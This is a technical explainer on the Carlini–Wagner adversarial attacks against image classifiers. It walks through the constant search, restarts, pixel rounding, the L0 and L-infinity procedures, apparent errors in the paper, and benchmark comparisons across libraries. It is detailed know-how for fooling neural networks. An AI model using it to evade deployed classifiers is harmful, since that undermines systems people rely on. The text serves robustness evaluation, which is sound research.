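4. Check at each iteration whether the image has the label t with a lead of at least κ. If it has, and it is closer to the original than every earlier success, store it.
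5. When the iterations run out, adjust c. If the run produced a success, its c becomes the new upper bound; if not, its c becomes the new lower bound. The next c is the midpoint of the two bounds. As long as no run has succeeded, multiply c by ten instead.
6. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of search steps is complete.
7. Run gradient descent again from random points near the original image, and store any closer success.
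8. Round every pixel of the stored image to the nearest of the 256 levels that an image file can hold.
9. If the rounding has undone the target label, change one pixel value at a time until the label returns.

Steps 1 to 6 follow a lightly modified copy of Carlini's file that Chen and colleagues distribute with their own attack. Steps 7 to 9 come from the paper and are missing from the file, so the file searches from a single starting point and produces an image whose pixel values are not yet whole levels.

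Because of step 4, the attack returns the best image from any iteration of any run, so a badly chosen c late in the search can't spoil an earlier result. The code can also attack many images in parallel, each with its own c and bounds.

### Why the smallest successful c

A small linear example shows what c does. Suppose the logit margin starts at 4 and depends on 400 mid-grey pixels. Raising any one of them by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.01, so the margin's derivative with respect to each pixel is −0.1, and the gradient has an L2 norm of √(400 × 0.1²) = 2. The smallest L2 change that brings the margin to zero raises all 400 pixels by 0.1. Its L2 distance is √(400 × 0.1²) = 2, which is also the margin divided by the gradient norm, 4/2.

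Now let the attack move the image a distance s in this best direction. With κ = 0, the objective is

s² + c·max(4 − 2s, 0)

Before the boundary, the objective's derivative is 2s − 2c, which is zero at s = c. With c = 1, the image therefore moves a distance of 1, halfway to the boundary, and stops because moving further would increase the distance penalty more than it reduces the loss term. The image reaches the boundary only if c is at least 2. Beyond the boundary the loss is flat, so the image still stops at 2 when c is larger.

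The same calculation for a margin m and a gradient norm g gives a threshold of c = 2m/g². If all logits become 100 times larger, m and g both grow by a factor of 100 and the threshold falls from 2 to 0.02, so the search adjusts to the rescaled network by finding a smaller c.

In the example, every c from 2 upwards gives the same answer. With an exact optimiser, this would be true for any network once c was large enough for the attack to succeed, because the hinge is zero throughout the target class and only the distance is left to reduce. An attacker could then simply choose a very large c.

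Gradient descent is not exact, and in practice a large c worsens the result. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with f6 on MNIST for values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values produced adversarial examples further from the originals. A large c makes the early steps overly greedy, whereas with the smallest c that works, gradient descent reduces both terms together.

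Choosing the smallest successful c is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't always give the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of attacks the distortion was within 5% of what the best c would give, and in 98% it was within 30%. Storing every successful result recovers part of the difference, because the search also tries larger values of c on its way down.

### Nine search steps from c = 0.001

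The paper calls its method "modified binary search" without giving the rule for raising c in the L2 attack. Carlini's file has it: after a failure, c goes up tenfold until some run has succeeded, and from then on the search halves the interval between the bounds. In the linear example, with exact minimisation at each step, the nine default steps go like this:

| Search step | c | Distance reached | Target label | Next c |
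|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | no | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | no | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | yes | 5.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | yes | 3.25 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | yes | 2.125 |
| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | yes | 1.5625 |
| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | no | – |

The smallest successful value of c is 2.125, about 6% above the true threshold. The first four steps only find the right order of magnitude. If c had doubled after each failure instead, it would have reached only 0.256 by the ninth step, and the attack would have failed on a network it can easily fool.

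The outcome at step 9 could be different in a real run, because the file counts a descent as successful if any iteration produces the target label, while Carlini and Wagner define success by the solution at the end of the descent. Adam's momentum can carry the image a little past the point where the two terms balance. At c = 1.5625 the image might briefly cross the boundary at 2, and the file would then store that image and lower c again.

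Starting at 0.001, nine steps can raise c to 100,000 at most. That is more than enough for the logit-margin loss on an ordinary network, but f4 needed a c of about a million on average, so the default search would often have ended before c was large enough. The search lowers c more slowly, halving it each time, so if every run succeeds c ends near 0.000004.

When the search has ten or more steps, the file uses the last one to repeat the descent at the smallest c that has succeeded so far. If no c has succeeded, the last step uses the upper bound of 10¹⁰.

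### Random restarts

Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, a point from which every small move makes the objective worse even though a better point exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore also start from several random points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, half of the volume lies beyond 99.9% of the radius. The restarts therefore begin about as far from the original as the best known adversarial example, but in random directions, and they can lead to minima that a descent from the original image would miss. Many of the starting points are not valid images, since any noise that darkens a black pixel takes it below zero. The attack has to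 move these points back into range before converting them to w.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Gradient descent treats each pixel value as a real number, but an ordinary image file stores it as one of 256 levels, the whole numbers from 0 to 255. On the scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Carlini and Wagner ignore this restriction during the search, then round each value of 255·x′ to the nearest whole number. The original pixels already lie on these levels, so rounding erases every change smaller than half the gap between levels.

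Rounding rarely affects whether earlier attacks succeed. Fast gradient sign with ε = 0.1, for example, moves each pixel by about 25 levels. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, their mean L2 size for a random target is 0.33, which is about 1.5 levels per number if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image.

On the ImageNet network, the mean L2 distance for the easiest target is 0.32. If the change were spread evenly over the image's 268,203 numbers, each would move by less than a sixth of a level, and rounding would remove the whole change. Actual changes are uneven, so the larger ones survive rounding, but the network may no longer give the image the target label.

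When rounding damages the result, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, always to another whole level. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates are for images after rounding and repair. Saving the released file's output as an ordinary image rounds it without the repair, so anyone who does this should check the label again.

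### Settings in the paper and in released code

The released code runs a shorter search than the 20 steps of 10,000 iterations that Carlini and Wagner used to compare losses. Chen and colleagues describe the code's "default setting" as nine steps with 1,000 iterations, an initial c of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. The copy of the file that they distribute has the same defaults, except that it sets the iterations to 10,000.

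The lower number probably comes from the sample script, *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), which overrides the default with 1,000. The L0 attack, in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), also has a default of 1,000, which may have added to the confusion. "Default settings" for the L2 attack in a paper could therefore mean either number.

Default values vary between libraries. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner*, which is based on Carlini's code, defaults to five search steps and 1,000 iterations, with an initial c of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.005. The table gives the maximum number of iterations each version runs for one image and one target, without restarts.

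| Version | Search steps | Iterations per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of losses in the paper | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| *l2_attack.py*, default | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| *test_attack.py*, sample script | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, default | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The instructions for the released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), describe every setting as a trade-off between strength and speed. Cutting the iterations to 1,000 usually weakens the attack only slightly, since Adam has nearly converged by then in most cases. But it leaves fewer iterations for pixels that change slowly, and a black MNIST pixel may need several hundred to become noticeably grey.

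Cutting the number of search steps can harm the results more. If the five-step version raises c tenfold after a failure, as Carlini's file does, it can't go beyond c = 100. In the linear example, it would succeed at c = 10, try 5.5 and stop, well above the threshold of 2. This doesn't change the distance on a linear network, but on a real one the changes to the image would probably be larger than necessary.

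In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, Grindstaff, Lindberg and Schkoda (2025) still begin at the original c = 0.001 and search up to 10¹⁰, though with a learning rate of 0.1.

The search over c multiplies the computation the attack needs, and several authors have tried to avoid it. Rony, Oliveira and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with a method that controls the length of the change separately from its direction. A simpler option is to fix c in advance, which *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests to speed up the attack. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents another attack library, presents c as a setting for the user to choose and says that a larger c gives a stronger adversarial example.

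On MNIST, a larger c made success more likely, but values above 1 also increased the distortion. Fixing c makes failures hard to interpret. In the linear example, an adversarial example exists at a distance of 2. An attack with c fixed at 3 finds it, but an attack with c fixed at 1 fails however long it runs. A low success rate at a single value of c may therefore reflect a poor choice of c rather than a robust network.

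## The L0 and L-infinity attacks

Gradient descent works well with the squared L2 distance, whose gradient acts on every changed pixel. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. Adjusting an already changed pixel slightly leaves that count the same, so the derivative is zero. The count drops only when a pixel returns exactly to its original value, and the gradient gives no direction towards it. The L-infinity norm has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner therefore wrote a separate iterative procedure for each of these two norms.

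### Removing pixels from an L2 solution

The L2 attack spreads its change thinly over many pixels, because squaring makes small changes very cheap. The L0 attack starts from such a change and removes pixels until the attack no longer works:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels only. If it fails, return the last adversarial example found.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the margin loss f at the new adversarial example, and multiply each pixel's gᵢ by its change δᵢ. The product estimates how much of the fall in f came from that pixel.
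4. Freeze the pixel that contributed least, which returns it to its original value for good.
5. Go back to step 2, starting from the solution just found.

An example image has four pixels, A to D, with values 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Its logit margin starts at 1.8 and falls linearly as the pixels get brighter, by 4 per unit for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The smallest L2 change that closes the margin raises each allowed pixel in proportion to its slope. The table gives these changes, with each pixel's contribution to closing the margin in parentheses.

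| Round | A | B | C | D | Pixel to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 (0.96) | 0.180 (0.54) | 0.120 (0.24) | 0.060 (0.06) | D |
| 2 | 0.248 (0.99) | 0.186 (0.56) | 0.124 (0.25) | frozen | C |
| 3 | 0.288 (1.15) | 0.216 (0.65) | frozen | frozen | B |
| 4 | fails | frozen | frozen | frozen | – |

In round 4, A would have to rise by 0.45 on its own, but it can rise by only 0.4 before it reaches white. The attack therefore returns the solution from round 3, which changes both A and B.

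Carlini and Wagner call the resulting set of pixels "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Here the set is minimal because neither A nor B is enough alone (B would need to change by 0.6 but has room for only 0.5). It isn't the minimum, because raising C alone from 0 to 0.9 closes the whole margin. Although C has the most room to move, the attack froze it in round 2 because it contributes little to a short L2 change, and the attack never unfreezes a pixel.

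The L0 attack's loop doesn't guarantee a minimal set of changed pixels. It stops when the L2 attack fails without the lowest-ranked pixel, and never checks whether the attack could succeed without one of the others. The L2 attack can also miss a solution that exists, which ends the search too early.

### The sign in the printed rule

The paper's formula for choosing the pixel to freeze is

i = argminᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ

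Taken literally, the printed rule freezes the wrong pixel. A useful pixel lowers f, so its product is negative. In round 1 the products are −0.96, −0.54, −0.24 and −0.06, and the smallest belongs to A, the most useful pixel. The rule freezes A, then B, and the attack fails once C is frozen too. It therefore returns C and D, even though changing C alone would be enough.

The problem is not limited to linear examples. When the L2 attack has converged at the smallest successful c, the gradients of its two terms cancel for every pixel that is not at its limit, so 2δᵢ + c·gᵢ = 0 and

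gᵢ·δᵢ = −2δᵢ²/c

The product is never positive, and the smallest belongs to the pixel that changed most. Here g has to be the slope of the margin just before the boundary, because the hinge in f makes the gradient zero beyond it. Carlini and Wagner describe the product as the reduction in f that a pixel provides, so they evidently had the opposite sign in mind. Carlini's released L0 code confirms this, since it multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and freezes the pixels with the lowest scores. The rule should therefore select the product nearest to zero.

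According to a footnote in the paper, ranking pixels by δᵢ alone is simpler but changes 1.5 times as many pixels. This is a little surprising given the equation above, because if the product is −2δᵢ²/c, ranking by the absolute value of either quantity gives the same order. The difference must come from pixels at their limits, from runs of the L2 attack that stop before converging, or from ranking by the signed δᵢ instead of its absolute value.

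The code makes the footnote harder to explain, because the score it computes is close to the simpler ranking that the footnote advises against. The code takes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the tanh variable w at the first image that reaches the target label. The hinge has normally reached zero by then, so only the distance term still has a gradient, and the score becomes 2δᵢ² times the slope of the tanh curve.

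For colour images, the code sums a pixel's changes over its three channels before taking the absolute value. If red rises by 0.1 and blue falls by 0.1, the pixel scores zero and is among the first that the attack stops changing.

### Freezing in batches and warm starts

Freezing one pixel at a time would take 768 rounds to get from 784 pixels to 16. Carlini's code usually freezes several per round, in order of score. It ends the batch after freezing a pixel with a score above 0.01, or once the batch reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. This size limit is nine pixels when all 784 have changed, three when 100 have, and one when 11 or fewer have. Getting down to 16 pixels therefore takes at least about 140 rounds.

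The 0.01 threshold does not suit every kind of input. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, adapted the attack for speech recordings and found that it froze only one audio sample at a time, which was far too slow. His version keeps freezing samples until it reaches one with a score above half the highest score, or until it has frozen half as many samples as the attack had changed.

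Running so many rounds is practical because each one begins where the last one ended, which Carlini and Wagner call a "warm start". In the example, round 2 begins with A, B and C at their round 1 values and D back at its original value. Resetting D reopens only 0.06 of the original margin of 1.8, so gradient descent has only a small gap to close. The warm start changes only the starting point, and the distance term still measures from the original image. With warm starts, the L0 attack was about as fast on MNIST and CIFAR as the L2 attack from a single starting point.

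### Shrinking a set instead of growing one

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, works in the other direction, starting with an empty set of pixels and adding them in pairs. Its early choices depend on gradients at an image that the network still classifies correctly and that may be far from the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a complete adversarial example in every round, so the only choice is which part of it to remove. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner argue that this gives more information than guessing which pixels might become useful later.

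The four-pixel example doesn't show this advantage, because a linear margin has the same gradient everywhere. An attack that added single pixels, steepest first, would raise A to white, which closes 1.6 of the margin, then raise B slightly, ending with the same two pixels. Shrinking the set should help only where the gradient changes between the original image and the adversarial one, as it does in real networks. Both methods are also greedy, since JSMA never removes a pixel it has added and the Carlini–Wagner attack never unfreezes one.

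### Why L-infinity makes gradient descent oscillate

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious objective:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

They got very poor results, because the norm penalises only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. In each step of gradient descent, the loss term raises both changes by 0.02, and the norm term lowers the larger one by 0.04. After one step the changes are 0.48 and 0.51. The second is now larger, so the next step lowers it, and the changes return to 0.50 and 0.49. The descent can repeat these two steps forever, even if reducing both changes and altering other pixels instead would give a better image. With hundreds of pixels near the maximum, each step lowers the change to one of them while the loss term raises all the others.

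The remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

With τ at 0.45, both pixel changes exceed the threshold, and the penalty lowers each by 0.04 per step. The loss term still adds 0.02 to each, so they fall to 0.48 and 0.47, then to 0.46 and 0.45. The penalty is zero for changes below τ, so the attack can change any number of pixels by up to that amount.

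The printed formula has δᵢ where this one has |δᵢ|. Without the absolute value, a pixel darkened from 0.9 to 0.1 would change by −0.8 and incur no penalty at any τ, so the attack would limit brightening but not darkening. This can't be intended, since the L-infinity norm uses absolute values. Two reimplementations take the absolute value: Villalba's *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (2020) and *attack_cw.py*, a version for the attack library Foolbox.

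### Lowering the threshold

τ starts at 1. No pixel can change by more than that, so the first round looks for an adversarial example of any size. If every change is below τ at the end of a round, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the solution it has just found. Otherwise it stops.

Suppose the largest change after the first round is 0.40. The next eight values of τ, from 0.9 down to 0.43, are all above 0.40, so those rounds achieve nothing. Both reimplementations skip them by lowering τ to the largest change actually present before multiplying by 0.9. With this shortcut, a run might look like this (the changes are invented for illustration):

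| Round | τ | Largest change found | Next τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.248 |
| 5 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.221 |
| 6 | 0.221 | nothing below τ | stop |

The result is the image from round 5, with a largest change of 0.245. If the search in round 6 was thorough, the smallest possible change lies between 0.221 and 0.245, so with a factor of 0.9 the result is at most about 11% larger than necessary. A factor closer to 1 would narrow this gap but take more rounds.

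The reimplementations also stop once τ reaches 1/256, roughly one level in an image file.

Both implementations test for success more loosely than the paper does. They check the label in each round but not whether all the changes are below τ, so they may go on lowering τ after the image has stopped improving. This does little harm in *attack_cw.py*, because Foolbox keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run. Villalba's version returns the latest one. By default it also ends a round at the first success, which may come immediately because of the warm start, before the penalty has reduced any of the changes. His code can therefore return larger changes than necessary.

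### Doubling c

Both attacks still need a trade-off constant, c. Carlini and Wagner start with a very low value, such as 0.0001, and double it after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit, such as 10¹⁰. Unlike the L2 attack, these attacks don't then search for a smaller c, so the final value can be up to twice the smallest one that works. This matters less here because the L0 attack uses the L2 distance only to rank pixels, and the L-infinity attack controls the size of the perturbation through τ.

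In the four-pixel example, the first round needs a c of at least 0.12. Doubling from 0.0001 gives 0.1024 on the eleventh run, which fails, and 0.2048 on the twelfth, which succeeds. Carlini's L0 code carries the successful c over to the next round, and 0.2048 is also enough for rounds 2 and 3, which need 0.124 and 0.144. In round 4 no value works, so the attack makes 36 failed runs before c passes 10¹⁰, which is more runs than the other three rounds take together. The code shortens the search by starting c at 0.001 and giving up at two million. It has an option to halve c after each success, which is off by default to save time.

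Whether a starting value of c is low depends on how the code computes the penalty. The paper sums the penalty over the image, while Villalba's L-infinity version averages it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so his initial c of 0.001 gives the loss as much weight as a c of about 3 in the paper's formula. The search may therefore begin well above the smallest c that works.

The upper limit on c can also cause problems. The L-infinity attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts c at 0.00001 and doubles it up to a limit of only 20. It runs at most ten iterations by default, while Carlini's L0 code allows 1,000 for each value of c. Anyone who tests a defence with the toolbox should raise both limits.

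## How small the perturbations are and what they cost to find

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with the best earlier ones for each norm. These were JSMA for L0, DeepFool for L2, and the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version for L-infinity. The new attacks nearly always found smaller changes, much smaller for L0 and L2 but usually only slightly smaller for L-infinity. The new attacks also took much longer to run.

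### The 2016 comparison

The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network 80%. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used Inception v3, a pre-trained network whose five most likely labels include the right one 96% of the time. They ran the attacks on the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly.

An attack succeeded if it produced the target label, however large the change. Fast gradient sign and its iterated version normally need ε to be set in advance, so the test used the smallest ε that worked for each image. Of the two versions of JSMA tested, JSMA-Z computes its pixel scores from the logits and JSMA-F from the probabilities.

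The table gives the mean distortion for random targets. Success rates below 100% are in parentheses, and in those cases the mean covers only successful attacks.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 | – |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 | – |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
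| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The table omits DeepFool because it can't target a chosen class. The fair comparison is with the Carlini–Wagner attack on its easiest target class. DeepFool needed an L2 change of 2.11 on MNIST, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 1.36. The corresponding figures were 0.85 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and 0.91 and 0.32 on ImageNet.

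JSMA was too slow to run on ImageNet. It scores pairs of pixel values, and an Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so each step would involve about 36 billion pairs. Scoring single values instead sharply reduced its success rate. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image, but this 0% success rate doesn't show how well it would do with unlimited time. They described their own L0 attack as the first published attack to cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet.

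Nearly all of the L2 changes to MNIST digits were invisible, though turning a 7 into a 6 was an exception. The L0 changes were noticeable, because this attack alters few pixels but can alter each of them a lot. In another test, the attacks started from a completely black image and had to make the network classify it as each digit in turn. In an earlier version of this test using JSMA, a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the resulting images. None of the digits were recognisable in the images from the new attacks.

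### Exceptions to the published claims

Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every norm and dataset. But in their results for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, their attack needed an average L-infinity change of 0.0092, while iterative gradient sign needed 0.0078. For the easiest target on ImageNet, all three L-infinity attacks tied at 0.004.

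Carlini and Wagner also claim that their L0 and L2 attacks reduced distortion by a factor of 2 to 10. This holds for L0 if the CIFAR-10 comparison uses the weaker version of JSMA. The factor then ranges from 2 for the easiest target on MNIST to 10 for the hardest on CIFAR-10. For L2 on MNIST, their attack reduced distortion by a factor of only 1.6 compared with DeepFool.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" also claims that the attacks do better as the classification task becomes harder. The raw distances can't show this because the images differ in size, but for L0 we can compare the share of pixels changed. For a random target, that share falls from 2.0% on MNIST (16 of 784) to 0.5% on ImageNet (410 of 89,401). But for the hardest target, it rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. Some of that rise may be because ImageNet's hardest target comes from 100 candidates and MNIST's from only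 nine.

The mean of 1.76 for MNIST also shouldn't be compared with the 3.47 for f6 in the evaluation of loss functions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the larger figure is probably a mean of squared distances.

### Changing only the lowest bit

Carlini and Wagner report that they could make Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest bit of the colour values. Flipping this bit changes a value by one level, for example from 200 to 201, which nobody can see.

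This matches the L-infinity distortion of 0.004 for the easiest target, which is one level of pixel intensity, the smallest change an image file can store. The three attacks tied because they had all reached this minimum.

Carlini and Wagner write in one passage that flipping lowest bits can produce "any desired label", but their averages don't support this. The mean L-infinity change was 0.006, or about one and a half levels, for a random target and 0.01, or about two and a half levels, for the hardest of the 100 targets. Many of those images must therefore have needed changes of two levels or more, which are still invisible but can't be made by flipping only the lowest bit.

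### Time per image

The 2016 paper gives no exact running times. Carlini and Wagner thought such figures would be unfair because they had written only some of the attacks to process many images at once. Running hundreds of L2 attacks in parallel on a graphics processor made that attack 10 to 100 times faster, but they hadn't done the same for their L0 and L-infinity attacks.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was roughly 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, which they had already made 50 times faster. No attack took longer than a few minutes on any image.

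An attacker who wants to fool a classifier once can wait a few minutes, but the time matters much more in adversarial training, a defence that generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the paper's MNIST network went through its training set 50 times. At one second per attack, attacking every image on every pass would take about 35 days.

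### The attack in AttackBench

Later comparisons give every attack the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It measured computation in queries, each a single forward or backward pass through the network, and allowed each attack 2,000 per image. All attacks were untargeted.

Their score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result of all the attacks combined. For each image, they take the smallest change that any attack found. They then plot the share of images that the network still classifies correctly as the permitted change grows. A stronger attack makes this curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The score is

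optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unchanged images, A is the area under the attack's curve and A* the area under the combined curve. Both areas stop at ε₀, the size at which the combined curve reaches zero.

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.5 and 1.0. An attack finds changes of 0.6 and 1.2. Here ε₀ is 1.0, A* is 0.75 and A is 0.8, so the attack's optimality is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. It would get the same score if its second change were 12 instead of 1.2, because the curve ends at 1.0.

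The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack is not among the top five L2 attacks for either dataset. The table gives its optimality, in per cent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks for each library that supplied a version. None of these versions was Carlini's own code.

| Library | Undefended | Certified defence | Training for unseen attacks | Gradient masking | Training with added data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
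| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| Best of all 42 L2 implementations | 98.9 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 92.9 |

AttackBench ranks attacks by their mean score, which puts the best version of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack 15th out of 42. DDN, the 2019 method by Rony and colleagues that doesn't search over c, ranks first. The Carlini–Wagner attack was only three points behind the best result on the undefended network, but much further behind on the network with a certified defence, whose training makes it possible to prove some robustness.

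These scores understate what the attack can do with more time, so the ranking is weak evidence of how it performs at its original settings. Most versions use up to 10,000 iterations for each value of c. Cinà, Rony and colleagues cut the iterations until the whole search fitted into 2,000 queries, which is enough for about 1,000 iterations in total. If nine search steps share them equally, each gets about 111, which is probably too few to turn a black MNIST pixel noticeably grey.

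The L-infinity attack did worse. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is among the five lowest-ranked L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 62.5% and a success rate of 86.2%. Its running time is listed as 2,314 seconds, the longest in the published rankings of best and worst attacks, while the top L-infinity attack took 626 seconds. AttackBench does not rank the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, which is not among its six L0 implementations.

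### Different versions of the same attack

The five L2 versions are supposed to implement the same method, yet their scores on the undefended network range from 65.3% to 96.0%. Part of the gap comes from how they compute gradients. The gradient of the logit margin needs only one backward pass, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues found a version that uses two because it computes the gradient of each logit separately. The pass counts suggest that this is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version, which made 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes on the undefended network, while AdvLib's made 999 of each. The toolbox's attack therefore completed far fewer iterations with the same budget.

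The Torchattacks version stopped after about 200 forward and 200 backward passes on the undefended network, well short of the limit. It fooled that network on every image, but succeeded on only 51.4% of images against gradient masking and 72.9% against the network trained with added data. Torchattacks users set c in advance, which could explain the failures.

The L-infinity versions differ too. On the network trained for unseen attacks, the toolbox's version scored 61.7% and AdvLib's scored 0.6%. AdvLib's version fooled the network on every image, but it scored low because nearly all of its changes were at least as large as ε₀.

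Results for other attacks also vary by implementation. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% for L1 on CIFAR-10 in its authors' code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the queries before it could try smaller changes. A paper that reports a result for "the Carlini–Wagner attack" should therefore name the library and settings.

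### Newer attacks and ensembles

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, introduced an L0 attack that keeps the logit margin but doesn't search over c. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation and minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/n)·Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ)

where n is the number of input values and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a changed value, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. L is the untargeted logit margin, cut off at zero, plus 1 for as long as the label is still correct. (The added 1 has no gradient, so it doesn't affect the direction of the search.)

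After each step, σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it when the image doesn't. Multiplying σ-zero's objective by n gives it the same form as Carlini and Wagner's, with c fixed at n, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A c this large would usually make the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack too greedy. It probably does less harm in σ-zero, because the threshold keeps removing unnecessary changes after the attack has succeeded.

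On one robust CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero changed a median of 11 values and took 2,000 queries and 0.73 seconds per image. The closest rival, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies, changed 16 values and took 4.68 seconds. Cinà, Villani and colleagues didn't include the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack in this comparison. That attack's 2016 average of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with these figures, because it comes from targeted attacks on an ordinary network and each pixel is counted once even if all three of its colour values change.

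*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several attacks and keeps the smallest change that any of them finds. It starts with seven minimum-norm attacks, and an algorithm divides a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among them, each time adding the run that improves optimality most per query. For L2, the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of fixed-budget attacks, on 12 of the 13 networks held out for testing.

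The Carlini–Wagner attack isn't one of the seven, so *Adversarial Frontiers* gives no rank, distortion or query count for it. Its absence isn't evidence that it would add nothing, since the algorithm also left DDN, the top L2 attack in AttackBench, out of every L2 combination. The algorithm selects attacks that find small changes the others miss, so it can leave out a strong attack that succeeds on the same images as the others.

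### Why the attack is slow

One iteration of the Carlini–Wagner attack takes two queries, a forward pass and a backward pass. The table compares the maximum number of queries per image. The total for *Adversarial Frontiers* includes random restarts, but the Carlini–Wagner figures do not.

| Attack and settings | Queries |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2, comparison of losses in the 2016 paper | 400,000 |
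| Carlini–Wagner L2, default in *l2_attack.py* | 180,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, sample script | 18,000 |
| Largest combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* | 12,000 |
| Any attack in AttackBench | 2,000 |

Even the sample script, the lightest of the three original settings, allows more queries than the largest combination of newer attacks. For a targeted attack, these counts cover only one target class, so finding the easiest of nine wrong classes takes nine times as many queries.

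Most of the computation goes into the search over c, which repeats the whole descent 9 or 20 times, each time from the original image.

The small, constant learning rate and the tanh substitution both add iterations. The substitution does so because it slows changes to pixels that are almost black or white. Cinà, Rony and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of a step. The attacks ranked first also reduce their step size as they go, and few of the best use Adam or momentum. The attacks differ in many other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that these features account for their lead.

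The L0 attack runs the L2 attack inside another loop, and Carlini and Wagner found it much slower than the L2 attack alone on ImageNet. Under the batch rule in the released code, getting from 89,401 pixels down to 410 takes at least about 1,800 rounds, and each round runs the L2 attack at least once, which may explain the difference.

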